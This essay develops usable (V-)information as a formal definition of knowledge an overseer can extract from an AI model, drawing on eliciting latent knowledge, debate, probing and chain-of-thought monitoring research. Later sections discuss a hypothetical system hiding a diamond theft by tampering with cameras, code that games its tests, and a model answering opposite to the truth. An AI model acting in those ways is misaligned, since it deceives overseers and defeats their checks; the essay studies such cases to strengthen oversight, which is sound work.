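# Usable information as a definition of accessible knowledge in AI oversight

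## Knowledge in a model that its overseer cannot reach

AI oversight is the work of judging what a trained AI model does and whether its reports are true. The overseer is whoever does the judging, which can be a person, a team or another model. Overseers train models largely by comparing outputs with something they can observe, so a model may pick up facts during training that nobody can check and that nobody has trained it to state. *Inaccessible Information* (2020), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the example of a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Its trainers can test every prediction by waiting to hear what Alice says. To predict well, the model may represent in some detail what Alice is thinking, but it may still be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" The trainers can then get at that knowledge only indirectly, for instance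 by asking what Alice would say under various conditions.

Christiano calls knowledge that a model has but its overseer cannot reach "inaccessible", and gives examples to show how common inaccessible knowledge is. People can check what appears on a computer screen, but they want to know whether someone has broken into the computer. Likewise, reading a bank statement is not the same as knowing how much money they have. Christiano's comparison is a company run entirely on easily measured quantities, which would sacrifice everything it could not measure, from its goodwill to the quality of its code. Usable information, a measure of how much a predictor of limited ability can learn about one variable from another, is one candidate for defining exactly which knowledge is accessible. Any such definition has to match Christiano's informal notion.

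### What counts as accessible

A fact can count as accessible under two rules. The first, direct checking, covers any fact that the overseer can check using facts that are already accessible. This includes claims about what Alice will do and about what she would do under conditions that an experimenter can set up at random, though the overseer can check the second kind only probabilistically. It excludes claims about what she would do under conditions that nobody can create.

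The second rule is transfer. The simplest model that outputs some accessible facts will probably output other things too, and these also count as accessible. For example, a model that learns to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month, because the simplest way to predict the day was a physical simulation that works just as well over longer periods. Christiano does not know whether long-range predictions transfer like this. The accessible facts are the smallest set closed under both rules. To build this set, one starts with what the overseer can check directly, adds whatever the rules admit, and repeats until they admit nothing new. All other facts are inaccessible.

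A reader of the post objected that the simplest model might output falsehoods on matters nobody can check. Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made that weight accessible. He also sketched a definition that he called more formal but less correct. In it, every question is assigned a code, and the model is the simplest function that maps the codes of all accessible questions to their true answers. A new question is accessible if one can find a code for it that the same function also maps to the true answer. Read literally, this definition counts too many questions as accessible, since a yes-or-no question could use the code of any accessible question that has the same answer. The definition therefore depends on how the overseer finds the code. The reader also argued, and this seems right, that an overseer who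 cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer has little reason to rely on either.

### The last mile

Christiano expects transfer to fail for Alice's thoughts. Predicting her words may take almost all the work of figuring out her thoughts, but to state those thoughts, a model also needs machinery that turns an internal state into a description people understand. Christiano calls this the "last mile". Predicting words doesn't require this machinery, so the simplest model that predicts them will lack it.

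The extra machinery needed to extract a model's knowledge can be quite small. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system might keep one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a human guard thinks in a few categories, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A short program can translate the variables into these categories by going through the points, finding the diamond and picking the category that fits. Training on the guards' answers may still fail to produce that program, because a human simulator, which reports whatever a human would believe after watching the video, fits those answers equally well.

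*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* puts the difficulty in terms of reward. It describes a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics, where people train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network predicts the planets' positions accurately, so presumably it has found something like Newton's laws. Nobody can read the laws off its weights. Nor can anyone reward it for stating them correctly, since nobody knows what a correct statement would look like, and a reward for short, plausible explanations need not produce correct ones. A commenter on the post pointed out that people predicted positions in the sky from ancient times without Newton's laws, so accurate prediction alone does not prove that the network contains them. A definition of accessible knowledge has to address both whether a model holds a fact and whether the overseer can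 get it out.

### Overseers with AI assistance

What an overseer can check depends on the help available. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a human H breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of X, the model in training, and combines their answers. X learns to predict the answers of the whole team, which improve as X does. At the start X answers at random and the team is no better than H alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. A human with this kind of help is an amplified overseer. On five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-vertex graph, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It used tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions up, while ordinary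 training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program replaced H, so the results do not show whether people can break up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

Debate is another form of help, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a human decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (2018) replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The paper proves that optimal play before such a judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Experts believe this class contains far more problems than the judge could solve alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the transcript, with a number of queries that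 grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size.

Christiano nonetheless thinks it implausible that either scheme is enough on its own, because training will eventually produce knowledge that amplification never does. For example, a programmer may have a hunch that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, but be able to say little in its defence except that similar hunches have tended to come true. A large network may hold a vast number of such hunches, which training kept because they predicted well, and there may be no chain of small, checkable steps behind any of them. The theorems about debate do not cover this case, because they concern questions whose answers can be computed from the question alone.

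Access to the training data would help somewhat. *Towards formalizing universality* is about when a question-answering system knows at least as much as some other computation. It considers an extreme case, a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The program arguably contains a great deal about them, but only in terms of atoms. A large enough team of assisted humans could search for "bridging" hypotheses that connect atoms to people, and keep those that explain facts the team already has. The post offers this as early thinking, and it is an open question whether such a search would recover everything.

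### What the definition leaves open

Christiano acknowledges that the definition leaves out a lot of nuance. Claims can be more or less checkable, but Christiano asks only whether anyone could test a claim even once during training. The definition also ignores the effort a test requires, so a claim that takes a minute to test has the same status as one that takes a particle accelerator. The result on judge queries shows that one can count an overseer's effort exactly, at least when the overseer is an idealised algorithm.

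The definition also depends on who does the checking. It is written in the first person ("If I can check X myself"), and a chemist can check things that a lawyer cannot. *Towards formalizing universality* has the same problem. A debate judged by Paul may convince Paul that it captures everything a model knows, but a debate judged by Alice cannot convince him unless he believes that Alice knows everything he does. The transfer rule is also incomplete, because "the simplest model" is undefined until someone chooses a language for measuring simplicity.

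### Why mutual information will not do

Information theory has a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and it is the natural first candidate for a formal version. It is based on a prediction game. Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a predictor must give a probability to each side. Under log loss, the predictor's loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. A predictor that gives one half to each side has a loss of 1 bit every time. One that gives 0.9 to heads has a loss of 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.32 bits when tails does, an average of 1.74 bits. The entropy of the coin, H(Y), is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach, in this case 1 bit.

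Now let a witness call out the result, with one error in ten whichever side comes up. Write X for the call. The best a predictor can do is give 0.9 to the side the witness names, and its average loss falls to about 0.47 bits. This is the conditional entropy, H(Y|X). Mutual information is the size of the fall:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

If a second person hears the witness and passes the call on, again with one error in ten, the relayed call matches the coin 82% of the time and its mutual information with the coin is only 0.32 bits. By the data processing inequality, processing X without observing Y again can lose information about Y but cannot add any, so any result t(X) satisfies I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

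A fact can have high mutual information with what the overseer sees and still be inaccessible, because mutual information allows for any predictor, including functions that no one could compute in the lifetime of the universe. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which introduced usable information, illustrates this with intercepted messages. Suppose an enemy encrypts an order with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, and let Y be whether the order is to attack or to hold, each equally likely. Suppose also that the order is too long for anyone to find by encrypting guesses and comparing the results. With unlimited computation, one could work out the plain text from the encrypted text and vice versa, so both have one full bit of mutual information with Y. An officer who has only the encrypted text still can't predict Y better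 than a coin toss. Once the text is decrypted, the officer can simply read the order, even though decryption adds no information, by the data processing inequality.

An RSA-encrypted message differs from one encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that the sender uses once and keeps secret. With a one-time pad, the encrypted text alone has zero mutual information with the message, so no amount of computing helps. An overseer can use mutual information to distinguish RSA from a one-time pad, but not to distinguish RSA from plain text, which is what oversight requires.

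Xu and colleagues accept that the data processing inequality suits communication channels, where it limits how much a sender can get across, but they argue that it suits machine learning badly. It implies that the features a network computes from an image can never contain more information about the image's label than the raw pixels do, although the purpose of computing them is to make the label easier to predict. Once training has fixed a model's weights, its internal activations are a function of its input, so they cannot have more mutual information with any fact than the input has. Applied to oversight, this measure leads to the absurd conclusion that an overseer with the same camera footage as the model lacks nothing that the model's activations contain.

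Alex Flint (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The accumulation of knowledge*. Flint wanted a purely physical test for whether knowledge is building up in some region of a closed system. One post in the series, "Knowledge is not just mutual information", considers a shipping container that holds a computer with a camera. The computer scans the container for an object and stores its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position goes up, and one can measure this without knowing how the memory encodes positions. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal case and disturbs it microscopically, so the case also ends up with high mutual information with the object's position, even though few people would say the case knows where the object is.

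Flint's second counterexample is about self-knowledge. A computer that maps its own processor with an electron microscope is surely learning something, yet its mutual information with itself equals its entropy throughout. By this measure, a rock also has complete information about itself. Flint concludes that information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the information is useful and accessible.

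Other light and heat could soon blur the imprint on the case, whereas the computer's memory survives a rough measurement, so the case's score may well be small in practice. The measure still fails, because a roll of film that nobody ever develops could score about as well as the memory. The difference between them is the work it takes to recover the position, and how much work is too much depends on who is trying. Flint set out to define knowledge without assuming any agent, so this answer was not available at the start. The overseer's problem is easier in that one respect, because the overseer is the reader, and the measure that Xu and colleagues propose takes the reader's limits as an input.

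## How V-information measures what a limited predictor can use

Xu and colleagues keep the prediction task behind mutual information, including log loss, but limit which predictors are allowed. A predictor f takes a value x of some variable X and returns a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y, where f[x](y) is the probability it gives to y. It must also return a distribution f[∅] when it is given a null input, ∅, which carries no information about Y, instead of a value of X. A set V of predictors represents everything an agent can do with X, given the agent's limits on computation or data. V is a predictive family if it also satisfies optional ignorance, which roughly means that the agent is free to disregard X.

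Two quantities describe how hard Y is for such an agent to predict. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss without X, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss with it:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here E is the average over the values of X and Y, and inf (the infimum, taken over all f in V) is the lowest value that members of V can reach or get arbitrarily close to. V-information, or usable information, is the difference between the two:

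I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The best predictor without X may differ from the best one with X, so each has to be found separately. For text, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) does this by training one model to predict labels from the texts and another to predict them from an empty string. The difference in their average losses estimates the V-information. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) applied this method with the language model T5 to pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The full pairs gave 0.969 bits. The shared words alone gave 0.289 bits, although word overlap ought to have little to do with the answer. The error in such estimates depends on the sample size and the complexity of the predictor family.

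### Two signs and their product

Suppose X is a pair of signs (a, b), each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and Z records whether the product ab is positive. The pair determines Z, so the mutual information between X and Z is 1 bit. Neither sign alone has any mutual information with Z, because whatever one sign is, the other makes the product positive half the time. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats the same arrangement, written as an XOR logic gate, as the standard example of two variables that determine a third only together.

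Now let V be the log-linear predictors. Each computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c, with weights w₁ and w₂ and intercept c, and gives probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to a positive product. The null input is represented by two zeros, so its score is c. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use predictors of this kind as probes to read properties such as a word's part of speech from a language model's activations.

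With both weights at 1 and the intercept at 0, the four equally likely cases come out as follows.

| a | b | Product | Probability given to "positive" | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | positive | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| +1 | −1 | negative | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | +1 | negative | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | −1 | positive | 0.12 | 3.07 |

The average loss is 1.31 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from predicting one half every time. No other weights can beat 1 bit. The two cases with a positive product have scores c ± (w₁ + w₂), and the two with a negative product have scores c ± (w₁ − w₂), so each pair of scores averages c. For a given outcome, the loss is a convex function of the score, so by Jensen's inequality each pair's average loss is lowest when both scores equal c. Setting both weights to zero achieves this, so the best predictor ignores X and gives a constant probability. Because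 the event is fair, the best constant is one half, with a loss of 1 bit. The lowest loss is therefore 1 bit with or without X, and the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If someone computes the product and supplies it as a third input, a log-linear predictor can use the score 5ab, which gives an average loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, which is why the definition needs an infimum. The V-information is now 1 bit.

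Some linear rules do better than chance even though the V-information in the first case is 0 bits. The rule "call the product positive only if both signs are +1" is linear and is right in three cases out of four. A log-linear predictor can't use this rule to reduce its average loss, because its confidence grows with the size of the score. With the score a + b − 1, it would be most confident when both signs are −1, where its answer is wrong. Suppose instead that V contains predictors that divide the four cases with a straight line and can assign any probability to each side. The best of them gives a positive product probability 1 when both signs are +1 and one third otherwise. Its average loss is 0.69 bits, so the same pair of signs has 0.31 bits of V-information for this family. Choosing a family therefore involves assumptions about how an agent turns evidence into probabilities, as well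 as about which patterns it can detect.

V-information also describes the best predictor in V, even if the agent uses a worse one. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information relative to a shared family, although one classifies every case correctly and the other is wrong half the time. In the two-sign example, an agent who has the product but leaves its weight at zero learns nothing from it.

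### Why the agent must be free to ignore X

Optional ignorance is the condition that if any predictor in V returns a distribution P for some input, V also contains a predictor that returns P for every input, including the null input. Without this condition, V-information can be negative, and it can be positive for an input that is independent of Y.

V-information, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), is never negative. To prove this, take any f in V and let P be its output on the null input. By optional ignorance, V contains a predictor that returns P for every x. Given X, this predictor has the same loss as f without X. The agent can therefore do at least as well with X as without it, so H_V(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y).

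The condition fails if both weights of the log-linear predictor are frozen at 1 and only the intercept is free. The best intercept is 0 with or without the signs, but the loss is 1 bit without them and the table's 1.31 bits with them. The V-information would therefore be −0.31 bits, which means an agent forced to act on the signs is better off not seeing them. Hewitt and colleagues give a more realistic case, a neural network whose first layer has random weights that training cannot change. That layer mixes its inputs, and no setting of the later layers can discard one input and keep another.

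Second, V-information is zero when X and Y are independent. For a fixed x, let P be the distribution f[x]. Because Y does not depend on x, the average loss for that x is the average loss of P. By optional ignorance, some predictor in V also returns P for the null input, so this loss is at least H_V(Y). This holds for every x, so averaging over x gives H_V(Y|X) ≥ H_V(Y). The first result gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal.

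This proof uses optional ignorance in the other direction, since it requires that any prediction possible with an input also be possible without one. A log-linear predictor with no intercept does not meet this requirement. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and X is always 1. With the null input, which enters as zero, the predictor can only give heads a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. With X as input, it can use a weight that gives heads a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.47 bits. The measure would therefore assign 0.53 bits of information about the coin to an input that never changes.

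A neural network meets this condition if it can ignore an input by setting the weights on it to zero. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* and Zhang and colleagues both note that most neural models qualify if no parameters stay frozen during fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues restate the condition without the null input, by feeding the predictor an arbitrary constant in place of whatever the agent does not know. They prove that this version gives the same values for a single input. It is much simpler with several inputs, which helps with conditional V-information, the gain from X when the agent already has something else.

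Both properties concern averages, so a single observation can still mislead. In the earlier example, a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss and is wrong one time in ten. When the report is right, a predictor that assigns 0.9 to the reported side gains log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits over one that assigns 0.5 to each side. When the report is wrong, it loses 2.32 bits. The average gain is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information. The gain or loss in each case is called pointwise V-information, and as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, a negative value means the predictor would have done better by ignoring its input.

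### What happens as the family grows

If a more capable agent has a set of predictors U that contains every predictor in V and some more, then H_U(Y) ≤ H_V(Y) and H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X), because each entropy is a minimum over the available predictors, and adding predictors cannot raise a minimum.

V-information is zero for every X when the family contains only constant predictors, and it equals mutual information when the family contains all predictors. Xu and colleagues prove the second case by splitting a predictor's average loss into two parts. The first is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which no predictor can avoid. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for giving probabilities that differ from the true ones. This penalty is never negative, and it is zero for the predictor that returns the true conditional probabilities. The family of all predictors includes that one,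 so the family's conditional V-entropy is exactly H(Y|X). The same argument without X gives H(Y).

The same split works for any family, and leads to a formula that accounts for most of the measure's behaviour:

I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) + (smallest penalty without X) − (smallest penalty with X)

Both penalties are minima over the predictors in V. For log-linear predictors and the two signs, the first is zero and the second is 1 bit, so the formula gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The formula also implies that V-information equals mutual information whenever V can give the true distribution of Y both with and without X, even if V does not contain every predictor.

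V-information does not always rise steadily from zero to mutual information as the family grows. A larger family can lower the loss both with and without the signs, and V-information falls if the loss without them drops more. For example, an overconfident agent might be able to apply any rule to the two signs but state only a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Without the signs, its average loss is 1.737 bits. With them, it can always put 0.9 on the right answer, so its loss is 0.152 bits. The V-information is the difference, 1.585 bits, which is more than the entire entropy of Z. If the agent can also state a probability of 0.5, its loss without the signs drops to 1 bit and its loss with them stays at 0.152 bits. The V-information therefore falls to 0.848 bits, just over half its earlier value, even though the agent can now do more.

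The first figure is high because the overconfident agent's baseline is needlessly bad, and part of the gain from seeing X only makes up for that. Holding the baseline fixed avoids this problem. If every family in a comparison contains a predictor that returns the true overall frequencies of Y when it has no input, then H_V(Y) = H(Y) for all of them. Enlarging the family then never lowers V-information, which cannot exceed the mutual information. Log-linear predictors of a yes-or-no fact meet this condition if they have an intercept. Zhang and colleagues write that the information a limited family can use is less than the mutual information. That is safe to say for models that can learn the label frequencies, as theirs can, but the overconfident agent shows that it is not true for every predictive family.

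### Explained variance as a special case

When Y is a number rather than a category, one choice of predictor family connects V-information to least-squares regression. Each predictor in this family returns a normal distribution with a variance of one half and a mean, m, that is a linear function of x. Because Y is continuous, the loss uses the density at y, which is the height of the curve there, instead of a probability. In nats (natural-log units), the loss is (y − m)² plus a constant, so the predictor with the lowest average loss is the least-squares fit.

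Without X, the best prediction is the mean of Y, and the average squared error is the variance of Y. With X, regression leaves a fraction 1 − R² of that variance, where R² (the coefficient of determination) is the share that the regression explains. The constants cancel, which leaves

I_V(X→Y) = R² × Var(Y).

Xu and colleagues state this result for linear functions, but the functions also need an intercept. A line through the origin cannot return the same non-zero mean for every x, so a family of such lines does not satisfy optional ignorance.

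When the variance is fixed, the V-information depends on the units of Y. Recording heights in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the V-information by 10,000 but leaves the mutual information unchanged. If Y has a variance of 100 and X explains half of it, the formula gives 50 nats, or about 72 bits. If the predictors may also choose the variance of their bell curves, the V-information becomes −½ log₂(1 − R²), which in this example is half a bit in any units. This is a second case in which a larger family has less V-information. The cause is again the baseline, because a curve with a variance of one half fits a quantity that varies this much very poorly. Anyone comparing the accessibility of two numerical facts would first have to put them on a common scale.

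Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, score how well one network layer can reconstruct another as one minus the ratio of mean squared error to variance. Because the variance doesn't depend on the family of maps used for the reconstruction, they can prove that the score never falls as the family grows. They then compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models using three nested families: rotations and reflections, the same with scaling, and all linear maps with an intercept. In every pair, the larger family had the higher score. The smallest family doesn't satisfy optional ignorance, because a rotation can't discard its input, so two unrelated layers can score below zero. Adding scaling solves this because the input can be scaled to zero.

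### How computation creates usable information

V-information differs most clearly from mutual information in that computation alone can increase it. Supplying the product ab raises the V-information from 0 bits to 1 bit, even though it adds no new observation of the signs and the product has the same 1 bit of mutual information with Z as the pair. The increase occurs because multiplying the signs was the one step that log-linear predictors could not do themselves.

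The proof of the data processing inequality shows why the inequality can fail for V-information. If a predictor g does well on the processed input t(X), an agent who has only X can do equally well by running t and then applying g, so the processing gives no advantage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves a general version of this for any loss function with a finite set of possible actions, provided that the agent may use any decision rule. The failure therefore comes from the restriction to V, not from log loss. V may contain g without containing "run t, then apply g".

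Processing an input with t cannot raise V-information if, for every g in V, V also contains the predictor that applies t and then g. For example, replacing the two signs with their sum and difference leaves log-linear predictors at 0 bits, because a linear function of linear functions is still linear. Computing the product doesn't help a neural network with one hidden layer, because the network can already get 1 bit of V-information from the raw signs. Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value of a + b, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Whether a computation is useful therefore depends on which family receives the result. Many families do not contain every composition of two of their members, so an agent may gain from seeing the output of another agent that is no more capable.

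Hewitt and colleagues use V-information to defend the probing of neural networks against researchers who had concluded from the data processing inequality that probing is not meaningful. They argue that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. A code that assigns every sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of BERT, a well-known language model, as long as the activations also differ from one sentence to the next. The activations are more useful because BERT has already done computation that a simple probe could not do.

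Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang and colleagues prefer to say that computation makes existing information more usable and does not violate the inequality. They disagree only about wording, since both accept that the inequality holds for mutual information and that V-information has no matching theorem.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how V-information depends on the amount of computation separating two variables. They made short videos of two digits that move by fixed rules. By their account, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information could not reveal the order of the frames. They then estimated the V-information between frames, using an image-prediction network as the predictive family, and tried to reconstruct the order from those estimates. This worked for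 frames fewer than nine steps apart. At longer distances the estimates became irregular because the network tended to overfit, memorising its training examples.

Computation can also destroy usable information while the mutual information stays the same, as with the encrypted order. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a related result about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. They use a measure closely related to V-entropy. Among programs that run within a time limit, they take the one with the smallest sum of program length and loss, and the measure is that program's loss. A short, fixed generator might turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy, because the seed determines all of it, but it has close to a million bits by their measure for a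 predictor that runs in polynomial time and cannot break the generator.

### Why the measure has a direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. V-information is not symmetric, which is why its notation has an arrow. The example of the two signs shows the difference. For log-linear predictors, the V-information from the pair of signs to the sign of their product is 0 bits. In the other direction, the predictor is given the sign of the product and assigns probabilities to the four possible pairs. Its best loss without the product is 2 bits. With the product, it can raise the scores of the two matching pairs and lower the others, which brings the loss down towards 1 bit. The V-information in this direction is therefore 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit in both directions. An overseer must therefore put what can be observed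 on the left of the arrow and the fact in question on the right.

Larger families have asymmetries too, and Xu and colleagues give one-way functions as an example. A one-way function h is easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the standard definition, which Finzi and colleagues adopt, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute h(x) from x, but for any polynomial-time algorithm given h(x), the probability of finding an input that produces it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as the input length n grows. Cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist. Xu and colleagues write that if V contains all polynomial-time predictors, then I_V(X→h(X)) is much greater than I_V(h(X)→X).

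How much greater depends on the function. Suppose that h is a one-way permutation, which matches every n-bit string with exactly one n-bit string, and that X is a uniformly random n-bit string. Then h(X) is also uniform, so each has a V-entropy of n bits. A predictor given x can compute h(x) and assign it probability 1, so it has no loss and the V-information from X to h(X) is n bits. Now suppose that a predictor given h(x) has an average loss of L bits when predicting x. A guess drawn from its predicted distribution is then correct with probability at least 2^(−L), again by Jensen's inequality. If one can draw such guesses in polynomial time, then because h is one-way, for every constant c this probability must be smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough, so L must exceed c·log₂ n. Finzi and colleagues prove a gap of the same size for their own measure.

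A gap larger than any multiple of log n can still be a small part of n. For example, a function can copy the first half of its n-bit input and apply a one-way permutation to the second half. This function is one-way because nobody can recover the second half efficiently, but anyone can read the first half from the output. The V-information is n bits from input to output and at least n/2 bits from output to input. Xu and colleagues' claim that the first is "much greater" than the second therefore holds for functions that hide nearly everything about their input, but not for every one-way function.

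Trained networks show this kind of asymmetry too. Finzi and colleagues used a cellular automaton called rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe rule 30 is one-way, though it differs from the functions used in cryptography. A network reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the row eight steps ahead, but its loss stayed above that minimum when it had to work out the starting row from the later one.

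Finzi and colleagues found a milder asymmetry in records of chess games. They trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the reverse order. The total entropy is the same either way, but with enough training compute the reverse order had the higher loss, since working out the moves from a position is harder than playing through them. With little compute the gap disappeared, probably because, they suggest, the models could then learn only surface patterns that are the same in both orders.

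## Defining accessible knowledge with V-information

V-information is defined in terms of evidence X, a fact Y to predict from it, and a family V of predictors that represents whoever reads the evidence. Oversight has the same parts, which suggests a definition of accessible knowledge. Over a distribution D of situations, Y is accessible from X to the degree that I_V(X→Y) is high, where V matches what the overseer can do.

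No published work states this definition as a whole. It uses a measure from Xu and colleagues, which they applied to machine-learning tasks such as recovering the structure of a dataset, to make the informal notion of accessible information precise. Choosing V is the hardest part and is a subject in itself. Once V is chosen, someone still has to decide what the overseer reads, what exactly the fact is, which situations count and how many bits are enough.

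### What the overseer reads

In the example of the AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. If the two worlds are equally likely, the footage has zero mutual information with the theft, so no predictor can use it to learn whether the theft happened. In the account by Christiano and colleagues, the human evaluators also see the system's planned actions. The actions may settle whether the diamond is gone, which would raise the mutual information to one bit, but an overseer who cannot work out their effects still has almost no V-information about the theft. That overseer needs help understanding the actions, whereas an overseer with only the footage needs more sensors.

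The overseer can also read the model, and which part it reads matters a good deal. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compares probing a model's activations with prompting it for answers. In recognising rhetorical parallelism, a probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.93 for mean average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, while prompting the same model scored 0.18. For analogies between stories, probes and prompts both scored about 0.35 with open models. Changing X from activations to answers would therefore change the verdict on whether knowledge of parallelism is accessible, but would leave the verdict on analogies about the same.

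The model's "answer" could mean a bare yes or no, or the scores behind it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones almost as well as a probe did. The probe's advantage was 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The stated answers were worse because the models leaned towards one answer by a roughly constant amount. Correcting that lean with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in the smaller model and from 85% to 94% in the larger. If X is the scores, a family with an intercept can correct a constant lean, so the lean does not reduce V-information. But if X is the bare answer and the lean is strong enough that the model always says "yes", X has no V-information about anything.

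Written reasoning can also make information more usable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before its output and predict some attribute of that output, such as whether a program games its tests. They assume the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output. Given the prompt, the reasoning therefore cannot carry more mutual information about the attribute than the output does, by the data processing inequality. It can still be more usable, because a remark that the program will return the expected test values is easier to understand than the program. They also prove that reasoning can be informative about the output but useless to the monitor. For instance, notes on what to name the variables help to predict the code but not whether it cheats.

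### What counts as the fact

V-information about Y can be positive only if Y varies. Paris is the capital of France in every situation, so that fact has zero entropy, and its V-information is zero even for an overseer who knows it. The definition therefore applies to classes of facts, such as the capital of a randomly chosen country, or whether a proposed answer to a randomly chosen question is correct. This differs from the informal notion, which classifies individual facts as accessible or inaccessible.

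*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure, which can be applied to a single fact. It pairs each correct answer to a question with plausible wrong ones. A model's knowledge of the fact, relative to some method of scoring answers, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The study counts every paraphrase as correct ("Paris", "The city of Paris") and uses only questions with one answer that is hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. This measure uses only the order of the scores, whereas V-information also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low.

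Y could be either the truth about the world or what the model represents as true, and these differ wherever the model is mistaken. The vault's owner wants to know the truth about the diamond. But if Y is the truth, low V-information for a probe may mean that the model is wrong rather than that its knowledge is hard to extract.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because real and faked events may leave structurally different patterns across several measurements. A single camera recording video can be enough for this, but a single yes-or-no sensor is not. The paper calls the suggestion "quite speculative".

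### Which situations count

The same evidence can provide different amounts of usable information in different datasets. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* gives the example of the review "That was great!", which could appear in a collection of restaurant reviews or film reviews and would provide a different amount in each.

For an overseer, the important distinction is between situations people can judge and those they can't. Christiano and colleagues imagine collecting training data while a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. The overseer might have all the available information about tampering there. Once a stronger system chooses the actions, tampering may leave no visible sign, and the same overseer may have no information about it. A definition meant for oversight has to measure usable information in the harder situations, where it is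 difficult to estimate because nobody has reliable labels.

A high V-information estimate can also depend on a shortcut. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* found 0.724 bits of information that the language model BERT could use in a collection of posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Fifty potentially offensive words accounted for 0.490 of those bits. An overseer who only searched for those words would appear to have access to two thirds of the information BERT can use, but would lose that access as soon as people changed their vocabulary.

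D must also cover uncertainty about the model. Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question with the opposite of the truth. Its answers have as much V-information as perfectly honest ones, because the best predictor reverses them. Now let D contain honest and reversed models in equal numbers, with nothing to distinguish them. An answer of "yes" is then equally likely whatever the truth is, and the V-information is zero. An overseer who does not know which kind of model is answering should use the mixed distribution.

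### What the overseer misses

A low value of I_V(X→Y) does not show that a model holds anything back, since X may contain little about Y for anyone. To find what is there but out of reach, one can compare the overseer with a stronger family U:

inaccessible remainder = I_U(X→Y) − I_V(X→Y)

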